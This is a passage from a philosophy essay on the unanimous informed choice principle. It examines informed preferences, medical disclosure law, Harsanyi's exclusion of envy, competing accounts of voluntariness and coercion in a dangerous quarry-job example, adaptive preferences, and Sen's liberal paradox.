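Some information may be impossible to take in without a change of character. Norlin gives Rosati's example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her adviser, a fully informed version of herself, must feel for them. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what that adviser wants. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her, so a blunt woman who would like to be kinder has a reason to listen to a kinder version of herself. This answer doesn't apply to a woman who is content to be blunt.

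Shemmer's case of religious conversion is similar. The informed self converts, although the facts permit conversion but don't require it. We would need a view about religion to say whether he has learned something or merely changed.

The distinction matters for policies Q and R. Suppose being fully informed includes feeling what Cal's poverty under R is like for him. Ann might then give up her gain of 5 and choose Q. But Cal would also have to feel what that gain is like for Ann, and he might then choose R, so they could switch sides and still disagree. If they did agree, it would be because both had come to weigh her gain against his loss in the same way, and knowing how each life feels doesn't determine what those weights should be.

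### What doctors have to disclose

Doctors need a standard they can apply before anyone is fully informed. Under the professional standard, a doctor must disclose what responsible doctors normally disclose. Under the reasonable-patient standard, which a US federal appeals court adopted in *Canterbury v. Spence* in 1972, she must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Under a subjective standard, she must disclose what this particular patient would consider significant.

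*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2015, concerned what doctors must tell their patients. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which created a 9 or 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention it because she thought that serious harm was very unlikely, that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean, and that this was not in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was left severely disabled. The court held that the doctor should have told Montgomery of the risk. It adopted the reasonable-patient standard and also required doctors to disclose any risk they know, or should know, would matter to the particular patient.

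The doctor had decided which facts were relevant based on her own view of what was good for the mother. The court's test is better because it makes the patient's concerns decisive, but it still leaves some judgement to others. A doctor must guess what a reasonable person would care about, and she may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health.

These rules are workable partly because their purpose is limited. Valid consent permits a doctor to operate, but it doesn't show that operating is better than not operating. If the patient dies from an allergy that nobody could have detected, her consent was still valid. The unanimous informed choice principle is meant to show that one outcome is better, so a fully informed choice must take the allergy into account.

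### Preferences that Harsanyi leaves out

Suppose a new clinic would treat Ann's and Ben's illnesses and slightly lower Cal's medical bills. Cal opposes it because he envies Ann. The lower bills raise his preference satisfaction by 1, but Ann's recovery lowers it by 3. He knows all the facts, reasons perfectly, and still prefers to have no clinic. The three therefore disagree, and the Pareto principle does not rank the options.

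Harsanyi would remove Cal's envy before adding up utilities, because he excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice even when they are among a person's true preferences. Cal then gains 1, and all three favour the clinic. They agree because Harsanyi has left out Cal's reason for objecting.

Leaving it out may well be right. Harsanyi argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. He says that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". But this argument is about what people owe one another, and Cal has made no mistake about the clinic that information could correct.

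A defender might try to exclude Cal's envy for a reason that isn't moral. Adler's requirement that preferences be self-interested would do this, because Cal's wish that Ann stay ill is about her life, not his. But if Ben wanted the clinic only for Ann's sake, the requirement would exclude his preference too. A rule that excluded malice and kept benevolence would depend on a moral distinction between them. The self-interest requirement also may not produce agreement. If Ann's recovery would make Cal miserable, that misery is part of his own life, and he may be worse off with the clinic even if his wish about Ann doesn't count.

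It is also hard to say what belongs on Harsanyi's list. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal all start at 2, and a policy raises Ann and Ben to 9 but leaves Cal at 2. Cal objects to being the only person left behind. If his objection is resentment, Harsanyi ignores it, Cal counts as indifferent, and strong Pareto ranks the policy above the present arrangement. If it is a complaint about injustice, it stands, and strong Pareto doesn't rank the two. We can't tell which it is by learning more about the policy. Harsanyi wrote that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major advance, and he did not claim to have one.

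In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi separates the two questions more clearly. He accepts only two standards for judging a person's choices: the person's own interests, as his informed preferences define them, and the interests of other people that morality protects. If a gifted young man called Peter chooses history over mathematics, an observer may say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of getting a job, but not that he chose wrongly because mathematics is the nobler subject. Cal's preference against the clinic can be perfectly informed by the first standard, and only the second standard gives a reason to overrule it.

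### Does good reasoning make the principle circular?

Even the simplest version of "fully informed" contains norms, in the sense that it requires true beliefs and valid inferences, which are standards of good thinking. That alone doesn't make the principle circular, because we can tell that Ron is wrong about his medicine without deciding how much his recovery matters compared with anyone else's.

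A rule of prudence, such as the rule that people should care about next year's pain as much as today's, goes further because it already includes a claim about what is good for a person. Someone who builds such a rule into the principle can no longer say that a person's good is simply whatever she would choose if she knew the facts. But they can still argue, through the Principle of Personal Good, that what is better for each person is better overall. That argument isn't circular, because its starting point includes no claim about how to weigh one person against another.

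Using informed choice to justify adding up welfare becomes circular if an informed chooser must also give other people's interests their proper weight. Railton avoids this by giving two separate accounts. The adviser who determines a person's own good is improved only in information, imagination and reasoning. For moral wrongness, Railton asks what people would disapprove of if they were fully informed and also considered everyone's well-being impartially. If Ann, Ben and Cal met the second standard, they might agree about Q and R, although Adler leaves open whether even idealised moral advisers would converge. Their agreement could not justify any particular way of weighing Ann's 5 against Cal's 2, because they would already have had to weigh them to agree.

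By the first standard, Ann still wants R and Cal still wants Q. That standard accepts whatever people want once they know the facts, including the modest wishes of someone who has learned not to hope for more.

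## What does "free" already assume about rights and fair conditions?

Full information doesn't give anyone more options. Suppose Cal has no savings or income, and the only work he can find is in Ann's quarry. She offers him a dangerous job at low pay. He knows the accident rate and accepts because otherwise he will go hungry. Ann also prefers the deal because she profits from his work. She could afford to make the job safe and pay him decently, but she would earn less. The numbers measure how well each person's life goes, on a common scale.

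| | Cal | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| No job | 0 | 5 |
| Dangerous job at low pay | 2 | 9 |
| Safe job at decent pay | 6 | 6 |

Both prefer the dangerous job to no job. If Cal chooses freely, the unanimous informed choice principle ranks the deal above no deal, but philosophers disagree about whether his choice is free.

### Did others have the right to limit his options?

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that whether a person acts voluntarily depends on what limits his alternatives. If nature limits them, he still acts voluntarily, as when someone walks somewhere because he can't fly unaided. If other people limit them, he acts non-voluntarily only if those people had no right to do what they did.

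Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each member of the opposite sex is. The most desirable woman and man marry each other, so the second pair lose their first choices, and so on down. The last woman and the last man can only marry each other or stay single, though each would rather marry any of the other 25. Nozick holds that they still marry voluntarily, because everyone above them was entitled to choose someone else. He applies the same reasoning to a worker who must work or starve. On his view, if everyone whose choices shaped Cal's options acted voluntarily and within their rights, Cal takes the job voluntarily.

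Nozick's test requires a theory of rights. Suppose Ann's grandfather took the quarry from Cal's family at gunpoint. Cal faces the same danger, pay and hunger as before, and would give the same reasons for taking the job, but we can no longer use the test to call his choice voluntary.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that on Nozick's definition, a justly imprisoned murderer isn't forced to stay in jail, because the guards have every right to lock the door. Cohen also accused Nozick of arguing in a circle. Nozick defends private property as a system that respects freedom, but he must know who owns what before he can tell whether anyone's freedom has been restricted. A follower of Nozick can escape the circle by defending property rights on other grounds. Cal's agreement then does little to justify his situation, because we must accept Ann's ownership of the quarry before we can call his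 agreement voluntary.

### Did he have an acceptable alternative?

Serena Olsaretti (2004) argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* that a person can be free and still choose non-voluntarily. On her account, as Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, a choice is non-voluntary when someone makes it because they believe they have no acceptable alternative. Acceptability is objective, so going without food or shelter is unacceptable whatever the person thinks of it. Cal chooses non-voluntarily because he takes the quarry job only to avoid going hungry. A man who loved quarrying and would have taken the job anyway would choose it voluntarily, even if he would otherwise starve.

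Hirose, in a review of *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, sets out the reasoning that Olsaretti rejects. If Ann acts within her rights, she doesn't infringe Cal's, so she doesn't make him unfree, and he therefore acts voluntarily. Olsaretti denies the last step. She compares the worker to a man who hands over his money at gunpoint, since each acts as he does because the alternative is so bad. The economist Anthony de Jasay complains in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* that people can then be forced to do things although nobody forces them. But that is strange only if we are looking for someone to blame, since a flood can force a family out of its home.

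It is harder to say what should follow when someone agrees non-voluntarily. Bornschein argues that if such agreements were not binding, courts could not enforce contracts with very poor people, who would then find it harder to borrow money or start a business. Even a union contract that raised Cal's pay in return for dues would not bind him to pay them.

Bornschein also discusses an example by Gordon Barnes, in which a guide meets someone lost in the desert and offers to lead him out. The lost man has no acceptable alternative, but the guide does him no injustice. Olsaretti replies that it would be unjust for the guide to demand ten years of work at subsistence wages in return. That seems right, but the man's alternative is equally bad in both cases. The second offer is unjust because of its terms, and we need a view about fair terms to see that.

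Olsaretti's definition also makes the unanimous informed choice principle too narrow. The guide and the lost man both prefer the rescue, and it is plainly better than leaving him to die, but the principle doesn't apply if he accepts non-voluntarily. The definition avoids Nozick's reliance on property rights, but it requires us to judge which needs are basic and how much danger is acceptable. Those are judgements about what is good for people, which we were supposed to learn from their choices.

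### Is the job a threat or an offer?

People usually think that threats coerce and offers don't. But the two can have the same form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell whether a proposal is a threat or an offer, we have to compare what happens if the person refuses with a baseline.

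Nozick showed in 1969 that whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not be beating him at all.

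On Alan Wertheimer's influential account, a proposal is coercive if it meets two conditions. First, the person making it would respond to a refusal by leaving the other person worse off than he ought to be (the moral baseline), usually by violating his rights. Second, the other person has no reasonable choice but to give in. Cal has no reasonable alternative, so whether Ann coerces him depends on the first condition. If he refuses, Ann won't employ him. Her proposal is an offer if she owes him nothing, and a threat if she owes him work on decent terms.

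Garnett (2018) supports the moral baseline with two cases in *Coercion*. Two pharmacists each demand $50 for medicine that a patient urgently needs. One owns a private shop and is charging a reasonable price. The other has a public duty to supply the medicine free and wants a bribe. The patient has the same options in both cases, but he could justifiably ask for his money back only in the second. This is a good reason for courts to use a moral baseline when they decide whether a contract is valid. The baseline is less helpful for deciding whether medicine ought to be free, because it already assumes an answer.

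David Zimmerman tried to avoid a moral baseline. He imagined an employer who offers a tiny wage to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone there from building a boat. Zimmerman calls this offer coercive because the person would do better without the employer's interference. By the same standard, Ann would be coercing Cal if she had paid a bus company to stop running buses to a town with safer jobs.

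But Ann also prevents Cal from digging stone in her quarry and selling it himself. If that is interference too, nearly every employer coerces workers. The American lawyer Robert Hale accepted this in 1923, and added that workers coerce employers by withholding their labour. Someone who thinks stopping the bus is coercive but fencing the quarry isn't must explain the difference, and the obvious explanation is that Ann has a right to fence it.

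Ann may be exploiting Cal even if she isn't coercing him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that exploitation can benefit both sides. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* discusses why this is puzzling. If Ann is allowed to leave Cal without a job, it is hard to see how she could wrong him by offering one he prefers. Ann and Cal agree that the dangerous job is better than no job, but someone who calls the deal exploitative is comparing it with the safe job, and Ann's and Cal's interests conflict over which of those two jobs she offers.

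### When people learn to want less

Suppose that after ten years in the quarry, Cal no longer wants the safe job. He has come to think that decent pay and a healthy back are for other people. Ann also prefers to keep him in the dangerous job, so their conflict of interest has turned into a unanimous choice, even though neither job has changed and the safe one would still be much better for him. Philosophers call preferences like Cal's adaptive, because poor options have shaped them.

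Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster thinks such a preference is suspect because of how it arose. The fox's wants changed without his noticing, because he couldn't satisfy them. He hadn't learned anything about the grapes or deliberately trained himself to want less, as a Stoic might. One sign of this kind of change is that the old preference returns when the option does. If Cal would want the safe job again as soon as Ann offered it, Elster's account gives us reason to discount his present preference.

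This account doesn't require a theory of what is good for people, but it can be too broad. A man who slowly loses interest in becoming a concert pianist after failing every audition may be better off for it, even if he never noticed the change.

Sen is more concerned that adaptation hides deprivation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he described a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent rated their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were one of the most deprived groups in India. The survey asked about health rather than preferences, but it shows that severely deprived people may complain very little. Sen concluded that we should look at what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. By that standard, Cal's contentment doesn't make up for his injuries.

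Martha Nussbaum went further in *Women and Human Development* (2000) by listing ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's working environment. She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala where women did heavy work for less pay than men. Jayamma accepted this as the way things were, but Nussbaum would not treat her acceptance as evidence that the arrangement was good enough. She would say the same about Cal's acceptance of his job if it left him below an adequate level of any capability on the list. But her view relies on a substantial theory of a good life, which Cal might reject.

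Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), gives a narrower definition of the preferences that worry her. They conflict with a person's basic flourishing, they formed under conditions that made flourishing difficult, and we could expect the person to give them up under better conditions. A woman who eats less so that her husband can eat more may know exactly what she is giving up and be afraid of losing her home, even if she seems to think that she matters less. Khader therefore wants outsiders to talk to people before judging their preferences, and to work with them on changing their conditions. Someone following her approach would ask Cal why he prefers the quarry, and might learn that he doesn't believe the safe job would last.

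Uma Narayan objected in 2002 that outsiders are too quick to treat people with few options as dupes. She discussed women in a secluded Sufi community in Delhi who found veiling burdensome but knowingly accepted it, partly because they valued the standing it gave them. Discounting their choices would add disrespect to the limits they already faced.

We can partly answer this objection by respecting Cal's right to keep his job without taking his preference as proof that the job is better for him, much as a friend might let us do something she thinks is a mistake. But the unanimous informed choice principle uses people's choices to decide which outcome is better. If we leave out Cal's choice because it is adaptive, we overrule his judgement about his own life, and we need a good reason to think we know better. His willingness to take the safe job once he could have it would be a good reason,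 but the fact that Ann's other workers dislike the quarry would not.

### The prude, the lewd and the book

Even when nobody is poor or under pressure, what everyone prefers can conflict with letting each person make his own choices. In 1970, Sen showed this with an example about a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which Chang discusses at length. Prude would hate to read the book, but he would hate even more to think of Lewd enjoying it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more. They rank the three possible outcomes as follows:

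| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen assumes that what a person reads is his own business, so society's ranking should follow his preference when the options differ only in what he reads.

1. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it. Since this concerns only his reading, "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
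2. Prude would rather have nobody read the book than read it himself. Since this concerns only his reading, "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by weak Pareto it is better.

The outcomes are therefore ranked in a circle, each better than the next, and none is best. Sen proved that no rule that covers every possible set of preferences can satisfy weak Pareto, give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each, and always avoid such circles.

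If Prude and Lewd each decide for themselves whether to read the book, Lewd will read it, although both would prefer Prude to read it. Sen thought we should sometimes give up the Pareto principle in such cases, since the two men agree only because each cares so much about what the other reads.

D. K. Osborne denied that the Pareto principle conflicts with personal rights, arguing that the principle applies only when people agree and rights matter only when they disagree. Sen answered that the two can apply to different pairs of outcomes and their rankings of those pairs can still form a cycle together, as they do here.

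Nozick's solution is to keep rights out of the social ranking. People first exercise their rights as they choose, and the ranking can then guide whatever decisions remain. Someone could accept this and still say it would be better if Prude read the book, as long as nobody forces him to. This is a natural position for a defender of the unanimous informed choice principle, which is about what is better, not what anyone may enforce. But it requires giving up Sen's assumption that a person's rights determine which outcome is better.

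Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights, so that Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to. Russell Hardin and Brian Barry thought it strange to call such a deal illiberal, since the freedom to make contracts is an important liberal right. Sen replied that the deal would be hard to enforce, because Lewd couldn't be sure that Prude was reading. He also suggested that one of them might refuse the deal, even if it would make both happier, because he believed in minding his own business.

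Chang answers that enforcement problems don't affect whether the exchange would be desirable. And if Lewd refuses on principle, he doesn't, all things considered, prefer that Prude read the book, so the two no longer agree. Sen can still find a conflict by defining the Pareto principle in terms of happiness. But Chang has the better case here, because the unanimous informed choice principle is about what people would choose.

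But Gibbard's solution works only if people waive their rights freely. If Prude worked for Lewd and would lose his only income by refusing, we would have to ask the same questions about his promise as about Cal's job.

### Can we define freedom without morality?

Joel Feinberg tried to measure coercion by how much pressure a proposal puts on a person. By this measure, Cal's choice is unfree because he is under great pressure. But a very tempting offer can then also coerce, and so can a threat to pat someone on the back if he is terrified enough of being patted. Scott Anderson instead connects coercion with the power to enforce one's decisions, typically through force, violence or the threat of either. Ann uses none of these to get Cal to take the job, so on Anderson's account she doesn't coerce him into it, although she might if she had guards throw him off her land.

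Garnett thinks people use the word "coercion" for two things. One is a wrong, which depends on rights, as in the case of the pharmacists. The other is the harm of being subject to another person's will. Cal suffers this harm whether or not Ann wrongs him, because serving her purposes is his only way to avoid going hungry. He would suffer it even if she paid him a fortune, but not if a second employer also made him an acceptable offer. The distinction explains why people disagree about cases like Cal's, and it lets us identify something bad about his situation without first deciding who owns what.

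| Account | Is Cal's choice free? | What we have to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Yes, if everyone acted within their rights | Who has a right to what |
| Olsaretti | No | Which alternatives are acceptable |
| Wertheimer | Yes, unless Ann owes him better terms | What Ann owes him |
| Zimmerman | Yes, unless Ann blocked his other options | What counts as interference |
| Feinberg | No | How much pressure is too much |
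| Anderson | Yes | What counts as enforcement |
| Garnett, on coercion as a harm | No | How bad the alternative must seem to him |

So we can describe coercion without a theory of rights, but we still have to decide whether a coerced agreement should count. Garnett accepts that a person who suffers this harm may be better off overall for having taken the deal, as Cal is. If we ignored all such agreements, we would ignore many that help both sides. To ignore only the unfair ones, we would need a standard of fairness.

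A defender of the unanimous informed choice principle could adopt a thin notion of freedom, on which people choose freely unless someone uses or threatens force. Cal's agreement then counts as free, and it supports the true conclusion that the dangerous job is better than no job. Pressure does little to weaken this kind of evidence. Even a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint shows that he would rather lose it than be shot. But he doesn't show that being robbed is better than being left alone, and Cal's agreement likewise doesn't show that he should have had only those two options.

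Cal's consent can justify his working conditions only if we use a thicker notion of freedom, on which people choose freely only if their options are fair. Cal's choice then isn't free if Ann should have offered him the safe job. The safe job would raise his welfare by 4 units and lower hers by 3, so anyone who says she should have offered it has already settled their conflict of interest without any agreement between them.
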